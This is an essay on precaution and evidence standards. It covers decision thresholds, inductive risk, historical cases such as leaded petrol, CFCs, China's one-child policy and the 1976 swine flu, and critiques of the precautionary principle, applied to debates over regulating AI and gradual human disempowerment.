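*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two societies that use a possibly toxic substance whose damage builds up. Both face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to find out more about it. That society has a reason to take fewer precautions today, because it can adjust once it knows more. But adjusting to whatever scientists discover also makes its future more variable, and people often give something up now to protect themselves against such variability.

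The balance depends on two features of people's preferences. *Risk aversion* is how much people dislike a gamble, and *prudence* is how strongly they save when their future becomes less certain. If *v* is the utility that people get from what they consume, economists measure them as:

*risk aversion = −v″/v′*

*prudence = −v‴/v″*

Gollier and colleagues found that expecting to learn leads to more precaution today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In the most common family of utility functions, a person meets this condition only if they would accept an even chance of doubling or halving everything they consume, which many people would surely refuse. In one numerical example that meets the condition, better information lowered today's use of a substance that accumulates from 10 units to 4. When people could not remove what had already accumulated, better information lowered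 use to less than 2 units, because irreversibility gave them a further reason for caution. When people were more risk-averse and could remove what had accumulated, better information led them to use more of the substance today.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, argues that Henry's effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, though the effect fails when people are very unwilling to move consumption between periods.

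Defenders of precaution therefore can't justify acting now simply by saying that we will know more later. But this result doesn't show that precaution is unjustified. Gollier and colleagues asked how the prospect of learning *changes* the best level of precaution, and a society that expected to learn nothing might still need a great deal of it. As the OECD chapter notes, people gain nothing by delay if they can't resolve their ignorance, which is the same as setting *q* to 0.

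### Paying to keep the choice open

A government can make acting early less risky by choosing a measure it can undo. Suppose our measure still costs 5, but if the harm was never coming, the government eventually learns this and recovers 3 by repealing the measure. The recovery helps even if the government learns this long after the intervention window would have closed. The threshold for acting now rather than never falls from 8.3% to 3.5%. At a 10% probability of harm, waiting beats acting only if *q* is above 0.67, up from 0.18.

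These savings depend on the government repealing the measure, and companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it if it keeps out new competitors. A legislature that sets an expiry date can better justify the lower threshold than one that only promises to review the measure.

A government can also spend money to raise *q*. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argued that when regulators lack information about how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Suppose that better monitoring and a prepared response would raise *q* from 0.1 to 0.6. At a probability of 5%, our original measure loses 2 on average. But the increase in *q* raises the value of waiting from about 0.3 to 1.65, so the monitoring and preparation are worth paying up to about 1.4 for. A sceptic who is right to reject the measure may therefore still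 have good reason to pay for the option, because if she waits for proof without it, she is choosing to keep *q* low.

### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

So far, *p* has simply been a number given to decision-makers. Philosophers of science disagree about whether scientists can produce such a number without making value judgements of their own. They call the underlying problem *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

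In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner wrote that we would want to be much surer that a drug didn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles wasn't defective. He concluded that scientists must make value judgements as part of their job, since that job includes accepting hypotheses.

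Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, without accepting or rejecting it themselves. One finding may bear on many decisions, and a mistake may do more harm in some than in others. A union considering a strike and a minister considering a ban might both want to know whether AI is displacing young workers, but no single standard of acceptance would suit both. If an economist gives them a probability of 30%, each can compare it with their own threshold for acting.

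This division of labour fits the calculation well, because the economist supplies *p* while the union and the minister supply *L* and *K*. It also shows the problem with asking whether the evidence is "sufficient" without saying for what. But Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who settles on a probability accepts a further hypothesis about how strongly the evidence supports the original one. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Even so, a government can't use a scientist's degree of belief until she has decided that her work is good enough to report.

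Heather Douglas moved the argument to an earlier stage in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they choose methods, classify evidence and interpret results. They make many of these choices before anyone reports a probability. Douglas used research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, in which pathologists had examined slides of rat livers for tumours. Others who later examined the same slides counted different numbers of tumours. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour makes the study more likely to exaggerate the danger, while not counting it makes the study more likely to miss the danger.

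The same would happen in a study of whether welfare staff can catch AI's mistakes. Suppose a clerk notices that a payment looks wrong and changes it to another wrong amount. If researchers count this as a catch, human oversight will look more effective than if they don't. They can publish both counts, which partly rescues Jeffrey's position. But they can't do this for every choice in a long study, and a minister who received the results for every combination of choices wouldn't know what to do with them.

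Douglas's argument doesn't allow researchers to report whatever result would lead to the best policy. A researcher who raised her estimate from 5% to 10% because she wanted the government to act would be counting the consequences of error twice, since the government already considers them when it sets its threshold for acting. The inflated estimate would also mislead anyone who used it for another decision. It's better for her to explain how she treated the unclear cases and let others see how much the estimate depends on those choices.

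Scientists have good reasons to set strict standards for calling a result established. Other researchers build on published results, so one false result can waste years of work, and a true result that narrowly misses the standard can usually wait for a larger study. A government with limited time to prevent a harm may not be able to wait, and it may lose much more by missing a real harm than by paying for an unnecessary measure.

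The usual standard of statistical significance normally limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect. Meeting it doesn't mean that the effect has a 95% probability of being real, and a government needs to know that probability. Suppose a harm has a probability of 10%, and a study would detect it only 20% of the time if it were real. If the study finds nothing significant, the probability falls only to 8.6%. Taking our measure would still be slightly better than never acting, but even a small chance of better evidence arriving in time would then favour waiting. If the study finds a significant effect, the probability rises to 31%. The economist who ran it shouldn't tell anyone that the harm is established, but the government should take the measure now unless proof has about an 80% chance of arriving in time.

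## What happened when governments waited for proof, and when they did not?

Governments have made decisions like these before, usually without calculating a threshold, and we now know how some of them turned out. Leaded petrol, CFCs and China's population growth were slow-onset risks, or looked like them. The swine flu of 1976, a fast-onset risk, is a useful contrast because the American government found out within a year that no epidemic was coming.

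### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when the fuel ignites too early. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, but not whether the small amounts in exhaust fumes would harm the public. In October 1924 five workers who made the additive in New Jersey died within days of one another. The makers suspended sales, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference.

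Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Needleman and Gee describe this warning, which closely resembles premise 3, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

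Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, promised in reply that the makers would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed it was an actual hazard. But they would not give up so useful a product "on the basis of opinion". Nriagu (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that this promise carried little risk for the makers, since a hazard would take a long time to prove and they could always find some uncertainty in the evidence.

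Kehoe's rule put the burden of proof on the critics of leaded petrol. The medical director of a New York hospital wanted to reverse the rule and keep the fuel off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Nobody could have met either standard in 1925.

The Surgeon General appointed seven experts, who had seven months to study 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. They reported in January 1926 that they saw no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left further studies to the industry. For the next 40 years, General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, paid for all of them.

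The industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all but one dollar of his yearly salary. When he found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, he concluded that a little lead was natural and harmless. Critics objected that the fumes could reach everyone at the plant, so he tested farmers outside Mexico City, found lead in them, their food and their utensils, and took this as confirmation. He also defined lead poisoning by its obvious symptoms, and said that doctors had not found it in young children with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. Researchers have since found effects on children's intelligence at about 5 micrograms in a similar amount of blood.

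Kehoe had no uncontaminated comparison group and did not look for mild harm, so he could have missed the damage even if he was honest. Casper and colleagues have a similar concern about AI companies.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, overturned Kehoe's view. When he was measuring the age of the Earth, stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he looked for its source. In a 1965 article, he argued that Americans typically carried at least 100 times as much lead as was natural. (Needleman and Gee put the figure at about 600.) Kehoe's farmers had a typical amount of lead, but that didn't make it natural or safe. Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. After Patterson refused research money from Ethyl, the Public Health Service did not renew his contract and the American Petroleum Institute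 ended its contract with him.

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol. Makers of lead additives sued, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the order, ruling that the law allowed regulators to act before harm occurred. By then General Motors wanted unleaded petrol anyway, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that its new cars needed to meet pollution limits. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

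Americans had burned over 6 million tons of lead in petrol by 1985, and the damage to children's brains is mostly permanent. Acting earlier might have cost less than the industry claimed. In 1921 Midgley himself promoted a blend of petrol and alcohol, though he thought alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. In naval tests in 1933, a blend with 20% alcohol performed about as well as leaded petrol.

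Premise 3 was false for the country as a whole, since convincing evidence arrived while the government could still end the practice. But it arrived too late for the children who had already absorbed the lead. A standard of proof can therefore do enormous harm even if it only delays action.

### CFCs

Midgley also invented CFCs, gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed this loss of ozone.

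DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, much as Kehoe had promised for lead. But this time the government did not leave the research to the industry. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the theory in 1976 and found it broadly sound. Scientists could test its steps separately, by reproducing the reactions in a laboratory and looking for CFCs and chlorine compounds in the stratosphere. In 1977 Congress allowed the EPA to act on damage that it could reasonably anticipate, without proof that the damage had already occurred. A federal ban on most CFC spray cans took effect in late 1978.

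The ban was cheap because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps. It did not cover refrigeration, foam or solvents, and growth in those uses brought world production back up by the mid-1980s. The Academy's estimate of the eventual loss of ozone rose from about 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Someone waiting for the science to settle could have taken these revisions as a reason to keep waiting.

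In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this "hole". In September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later strengthened the treaty into a near-total ban.

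CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone over Antarctica will probably not recover until the 2060s. In a 2009 simulation of a world without controls, where CFC production kept growing, about two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The spray-can ban alone would not have prevented that loss, but it reduced emissions for several years at little cost. Scientists then discovered the hole early enough for governments to adopt the other controls that were needed. The timing was partly luck, because the models had not predicted such a clear signal.

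### China's one-child policy

China's leaders also acted on a projection. In *Just One Child*, the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes how a handful of aerospace engineers took control of population policymaking between 1978 and 1980. The most important was Song Jian, a missile scientist who specialised in controlling machine systems. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argues that Song boldly and arbitrarily changed models from the Club of Rome, a group known for warning that growth would exhaust the Earth's resources. He then persuaded the leadership that the only solution was to limit almost every couple to one child.

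Song calculated that if women kept having three children each, the population would exceed 4 billion by 2080. But the birth rate was already falling, from almost six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade, after a campaign for later marriage and smaller families. The high projection assumed that this fall would stop. Sahoo's model of gradual disempowerment similarly rules out a recovery.

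The leadership gave evidence some weight. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes renewed faith in empiricism and openness to the West, and Song's equations looked more scientific than the political slogans of the Mao years. Greenhalgh even thinks "scientific decision-making" helped by ending a political deadlock over population. But few officials could have checked Song's calculations, and the burden of proof fell on anyone who doubted them. Nobody had to show that milder measures would fail, or that the policy's benefits would justify what it did to people.

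Officials enforced China's one-child policy with fines, forced abortions and forced sterilisations. By the government's figures, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people in 1983 alone. Many families wanted a son, and by the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls. The government did not allow all couples a second child until 2016, and the population has been shrinking since 2022. Demographers still disagree about how many births the policy prevented, because birth rates also fell steeply in neighbouring countries without such a policy.

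In the cost calculation, *K* was enormous and *e* may have been small, since births were falling anyway. A demand for decisive evidence would have blocked the policy, and so would a requirement that its expected benefits outweigh its harms, as long as those harms included the suffering of the people it controlled. The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that coercive measures need a stronger justification, but it gives little reason to postpone measures that are inexpensive and easy to reverse.

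### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that the new virus had spread to more than 200 recruits and that people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Experts believed that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. But no cases turned up in the surrounding towns, and when British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four had only minor symptoms and two had none.

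The government did not require evidence that an epidemic had begun. A memo to the health secretary argued that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Anyone who wanted to wait had to show that waiting was safe. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), thought this would leave too little time to distribute it.

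The government had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, because manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have delayed production for months. But it did not have to start injecting people by the same deadline.

Starting in October, the programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the condition seemed at least five times as common among vaccinated people. Officials halted the programme on 16 December. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

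Federal, state and local governments spent about $124 million on vaccination and probably another $100 million on lawsuits and compensation. The 1968 flu pandemic killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. Suppose vaccination would have prevented half the financial loss from a similar pandemic. By the formula *K*/(*eL*), vaccinating was then better than doing nothing if the chance of a pandemic was above about 11%. Counting the lives as well would lower that threshold. Sencer and Millar, defending a programme they had helped to run, still think it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. This is a reasonable defence against critics who would have done nothing, but not against the committee member who wanted to store the vaccine.

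| Case | Who had to prove their case | Time from warning to national action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Critics of the product | About 50 years | Lasting harm to children's brains |
| CFCs | Scientists had to support the prediction, but did not have to show damage | 4 years for spray cans, 13 for the treaty | Loss of ozone into the 2060s |
| One-child policy | Doubters of the projection | About 2 years | Decades of coercion, and a shortage of girls |
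| Swine flu | Anyone who wanted to wait | About 8 months | About $224 million, and some deaths from side effects |

The CFC decision was probably the best of the four. Independent scientists could test the prediction, and the first measure was cheap and easy to undo. The swine flu decision was the easiest mistake to correct, because the question was settled within one winter and monitoring detected the vaccine's side effects. A government that acted wrongly against a slow-onset risk might not find out for decades.

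### How common are false alarms?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, another chapter of *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often precaution had led governments to regulate dangers that didn't exist. They searched publications and websites for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false positives, most of them from four publications.

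To count as a real false positive, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have taken action against the suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national reviews and scientific journals. They sorted the cases as follows:

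| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics had overlooked another risk from the same source | 7 | Hair dyes and cancer |
| Reducing the risk would create a different one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
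| False positive | 4 | Swine flu |

Another of the four false positives was a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. The other two were the American government's reluctance to approve irradiated food and its decision in 1971 to have farmers plant extra maize, in case a crop disease returned as severely as the year before. The destruction of the ozone layer is also on the list of alleged false positives, but it is classified there as a real risk.

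Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced", but their count can't establish that. Of the cases they considered settled, 28 were real risks and 4 (about 13%) were false positives. If all 32 unsettled risks also proved harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, the share of false positives would rise to 56%. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the review could also classify a risk as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating a company's contamination of its own product as proof of danger. If he was right, the share could be even higher.

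Hansen and Tickner also suggest that regulators make few false positives because they already try hard to avoid them, and accept more false negatives as a result. If so, this weakens the case for a lower standard, because we can't infer from a low rate of false positives under strict rules how many there would be under looser ones.

A policy can also be a mistake even when the risk behind it is real. The review classifies "DDT and malaria" as a real risk, but an insecticide can be harmful and still prevent more deaths than it causes. China's population was growing, so the one-child policy might not count as a false positive under the review's definition. Yet it was a far worse mistake than any of the four false positives the review found, so counting false positives is a poor way to measure the harm that early action can do.

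### What can these cases tell us?

People choose historical examples after they know the outcome. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that scientists had issued 200 warnings on evidence as thin as Henderson's in 1925, and that 20 of the dangers were real. If historians later wrote about all 20 but only 2 of the 180 false alarms, their readers would think that 91% of such warnings come true, when only 10% did. A government setting a standard of evidence needs to know the actual share of warnings that come true, which neither *Late lessons* nor the critics' lists of scares can provide. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies consisted entirely of false negatives. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but found no suitable ones.

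Scares that never led to regulation are easy to forget. Few people now remember the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, because it turned out to be wrong and no government acted on it. Leaving out such cases makes past warnings look more reliable than they were. It may also make regulators look less sensible, since the alarms they rightly ignored are not counted.

Prevented harms are just as hard to count. If the vaccination of 1976 had stopped an epidemic, many Americans would have seen only an expensive programme and no flu. We know the vaccination didn't stop one because the virus also didn't appear in countries that hadn't vaccinated against it. Scientists could estimate the damage that the CFC treaty prevented because they understood the chemistry. Nobody could be nearly as confident in an estimate of what restrictions on AI had prevented.

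The historical record also cannot include the kind of case that matters most to the argument against waiting, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future. Every example comes from a society that could still study its mistakes and usually correct them. Proof of lead's dangers came in time to ban it, but that is weak evidence that proof of gradual disempowerment would come in time.

A loss of influence is also harder to measure than lead or CFCs. Patterson could compare the air of the 1960s with estimates of preindustrial air, but people's influence has no agreed unit and no natural level to compare it with. If almost everyone came to use AI, researchers might also repeat Kehoe's mistake of treating a condition that everyone shared as normal.

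When refiners took lead out of petrol, blood lead fell within a few years, which helped confirm that leaded petrol was the cause. To test in the same way whether AI reduces people's influence, a country would have to stop using AI. If people's influence did not then increase, researchers still couldn't tell whether AI had never reduced it or had reduced it permanently.

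## Does the argument justify acting against any imagined danger?

If a country could give up AI and still not know whether AI had reduced its people's influence, a sceptic may suspect that someone could make the same claim about any danger. Suppose a campaigner claims that the hum of refrigerators is slowly destroying people's ability to trust one another. He says the damage will become permanent in 2040, but nobody will be able to prove it is happening until 2045. He wants the government to ban refrigerators now because, if it waits for decisive evidence, it will act five years too late.

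His argument has the same five steps as the argument against waiting for proof, and it is just as valid. When journalists ask why nobody has found any damage, he says the damage is still too small to measure. He could make the same argument about street lamps or chess, and choose dates that make each danger urgent. An argument from timing alone therefore can't distinguish a real danger from an imagined one.

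This objection succeeds against anyone who treats the fact that proof will come late as a reason to believe in a danger. If proof of harm from refrigerators can't appear before 2045, its absence today is equally likely whether or not the harm is real. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the missing proof doesn't count against a campaigner who claims the harm is real, but he still needs some evidence for his claim.

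The explanation also helps him less than he might hope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hum initially has a 1% chance of being harmful, and that any harm would have had a 90% chance of being noticed by now. Nobody has noticed any, so the probability falls to about 0.1%. Insisting that the harm is hidden doesn't raise the probability again, because harm that would still be hidden made up only a tenth of the original 1%.

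A government also cannot afford to act on every such claim. If it has 100 to spend on precautions and each one costs 5, it can pay for only twenty, and people can invent many more dangers than that.

### The mirror image

Opponents of AI regulation can use the timing argument too. Restrictions on AI might slowly entrench surveillance, because a state that limits who may run powerful models has to find out who is running them. They might entrench monopolies, because large companies can afford lawyers and licences that small ones can't. They might also cause stagnation by slowing research that would have led to new medicines.

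Proof of these harms could also come too late. People under surveillance may be afraid to report what it does to them. Nobody can identify the patients who died because researchers never found a drug, and if every country adopted the same limits, there would be no unrestricted country for comparison. By the time the harm was obvious, the agencies and companies that gained from the restrictions might be strong enough to prevent their repeal. Waiting for proof that restrictions do harm could then mean keeping them for ever, so the timing argument now seems to be a reason never to adopt them.

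This danger is more plausible than the one from refrigerators. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, points out that AI has already sped up vaccine development and protein modelling, and that strict regulation would delay such benefits. It concludes that nobody can yet judge whether AI's disadvantages would be worse than the loss of its benefits. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, gives the same choice as an example of severe uncertainty, noting that slowing AI research might help prevent human extinction or might delay large improvements in millions of lives.

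In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) makes this a general objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He argues that such a principle "leads in no direction at all" because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, since they all create some risk.

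Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value gains of the same size, so a job lost to AI may upset them more than a cure they never had. They also tend to think that nature is benign and new technology is not. They tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. And they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, which is how Sunstein explains why air travel causes a lot of public concern and heat waves very little. Gradual disempowerment is more like a heat wave, so people would tend to neglect it because it doesn't come easily to mind.

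Sunstein accepts that governments may regulate without proof and that even a low risk may justify a measure, as when they spend heavily to prevent terrorism, but he wants regulators to consider the risks on every side. Defenders of precaution reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, that he attacks a version few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This is a good answer for refrigerators, where a ban would plainly do more harm than the hum, but a weaker one for AI, where people claim severe dangers on both sides and nobody has measured either.

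### Pascal's mugging

Someone can make an imagined danger bigger even if they can't make it more probable. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun but asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway, promising to return the next day with ten times the money. Pascal refuses. But he admits that he wants the largest expected number of happy days, and that he values 2,000 days exactly twice as much as 1,000, with no upper limit.

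The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. On average, Pascal would gain 100 days for the one he gives up. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

The threshold for acting, *K*/(*eL*), has the same weakness. Whatever probability people assign to a danger, somebody can imagine a loss *L* large enough to justify the measure. If the government rejects the campaigner's 0.1%, he can raise *L* by claiming that the loss of trust will end in a war that wipes out humanity and prevents all future generations from existing.

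One reply is that bigger promises are less believable. Bostrom's Pascal uses this reply when he says that the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, finds it interesting that the mugger doesn't object. If doubling the promise always at least halves the probability, the expected gain never grows. That seems right for a stranger's promises and for disaster stories that the teller makes worse to keep the audience's attention, but it isn't a law of probability. For example, a dam above a city of a million people isn't ten times less likely to burst than a similar dam above a town of 100,000.

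Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion from one a thousand times smaller. If the smaller chance is right, paying would gain Pascal only a tenth of a day on average, so he should keep his wallet. The case for paying therefore depends on a distinction he can't make.

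Governments could also ignore every danger below some tiny probability, such as 1 in a million. This stops the mugger, but the result depends on how people divide up the dangers. Someone could split a danger with a probability of 1 in 100,000 into a hundred separate scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, and then ignore them all.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and supports his request with plausible claims about the long-term future instead of claims about magic. The future may be vast, and an everyday action could affect it, but the chance that this pint will do so is minute. Plausible premises about a danger therefore don't justify a measure unless it also has a reasonable chance of making a difference.

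Kulveit and colleagues' case for taking gradual disempowerment seriously doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. The measure in the earlier example, which cost 5, is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 8.3% likely. But if a defender of the measure lowered their estimate from 10% to one in a billion and said the whole future of humanity still justified it, they would be arguing like the mugger. One way to check for this is to cap the harm at a size people can compare with other losses and see whether the measure still looks worthwhile.

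### Can a precautionary rule avoid the objection?

In Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments agreed that if there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The principle contradicts premise 4 of the argument against waiting, which forbids action before decisive evidence. But it leaves a government free to reject a measure for other reasons, such as that the danger is far-fetched or the remedy too expensive.

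Principle 15 therefore doesn't support the campaigner against refrigerators, and it gives little support to anyone else. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions still complies with it, as long as they don't give uncertainty as their reason. The makers of leaded petrol spent decades demanding proof of harm from their critics, which suggests that Sunstein was wrong to dismiss such weak versions of the principle as trivial on the grounds that nobody insists on certainty.

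In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every precautionary principle has three parts, as Turner and Hartzell explain. A damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about its cause, and a remedy specifies what they should do. His scheme shows how much these rules differ:

| Rule | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy | Does it support a ban on refrigerators? |
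|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible | Less than full certainty | Don't use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures | No |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects still uncertain | Take precautions, and give the burden of proof to those who favour the activity | Perhaps, because it doesn't define a threat |
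| Sunstein's "strong" principle | Any possible risk to health, safety or the environment | Speculative evidence | Regulate, even at high cost | Yes, but it also forbids the ban |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Mere possibility | Take precautions | Yes, but it also forbids the ban |

Under the Wingspread Statement, by a group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, refrigerator companies would have to show that the hum was harmless. They would not need complete certainty, and the requirement would give them a reason to do research. But no study in 2026 could rule out a harm that remains hidden until 2045, so the companies could not meet the burden of proof any more than people who claim the hum is harmful could.

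Manson stated the catastrophe principle to criticise it. Blaise Pascal had argued that the mere possibility of eternal punishment was reason enough to believe in God. Critics replied that God might instead reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe in order to be safe. Manson argued similarly that any precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. For example, a ban on refrigerators might cause food shortages, which might cause a war.

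A rule to act on mere possibilities therefore can't guide decisions. Turner and Hartzell add that a rule can also require too much evidence. If people need strong scientific evidence before they may call something a threat, they can't apply the rule when scientists are uncertain, which is when they wanted guidance.

### Is precaution incoherent?

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) went further than Sunstein, claiming to prove that no version of the principle can guide decisions about potentially fatal outcomes without violating reasonable requirements of rational choice. His proofs use rough comparisons, such as "more likely", instead of exact probabilities.

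Under one version Stewart considered, people should prefer whichever option is less likely to be fatal and be indifferent between options that are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose two drugs each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but one cures 90% of patients and the other 10%. Under this version, the drugs are equally good, but any sensible person would choose the one that cures more patients. Stewart proves that this version conflicts with a single further requirement, roughly that a worse outcome should be less likely, all else being equal. He also notes that defenders of precaution could drop the part about indifference.

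Peterson therefore considered a more careful version. It applies only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, their chances are not negligible, and one option is *sufficiently* more likely than the other to lead to one. He showed that this version contradicts three requirements taken together:

- People can rank all their options consistently.
- They never prefer an option to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
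- If a poorer ordinary outcome becomes more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can exactly make up for it.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects some of Peterson's assumptions but doesn't dispute his logic. Peterson's method requires a complete list of possible outcomes, and people often want precaution because they can't write one. His third requirement also assumes that ordinary benefits and fatal harms are comparable, whereas some people think no amount of benefit can make up for a catastrophe. His careful version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option, so an option with one 20% chance of catastrophe could look worse than one with five separate 10% chances.

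Stewart shows that allowing for deep uncertainty and for values that people can't compare doesn't by itself remove the contradictions. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) uses similar results to illustrate how hard it is to reconcile precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. These proofs matter most for rules that give such risks priority over everything else. They don't affect a rule that compares a measure's cost with the harm it would probably prevent, because that rule permits trade-offs.

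### Avoiding the worst outcome

Some philosophers base precaution on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of why nobody should always follow it. The first option is worth 7 in one set of circumstances and 6 in another, while the second is worth 15 in the first set and 5 in the other. Someone following maximin would choose the first option, even if the circumstances in which the second is worth 15 are 99% likely.

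In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on criteria suggested by the political philosopher John Rawls, restricted the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

1. People can't estimate the probabilities, or can do so only very unreliably.
2. They care relatively little about doing better than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
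4. The possible outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner gives buying insurance as an example, since most people would give up a small sum to avoid any chance of ruin. The fourth condition requires dangers to be realistic, which excludes harm from refrigerators, but people still need some way to decide which dangers qualify. Gradual disempowerment might meet the first and third conditions, but many people care about what AI could give them beyond a tolerable life, such as treatments for diseases that doctors can't yet cure. If restrictions on AI might lead to permanent surveillance, the cautious option no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum, so Gardiner's rule doesn't apply and people who disagree about AI need another way to decide.

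Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, almost any decision rule will recommend it, so the case doesn't show what to do when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule fits our intuitions about the main examples, and suggests that several practices from navigation fit them better.

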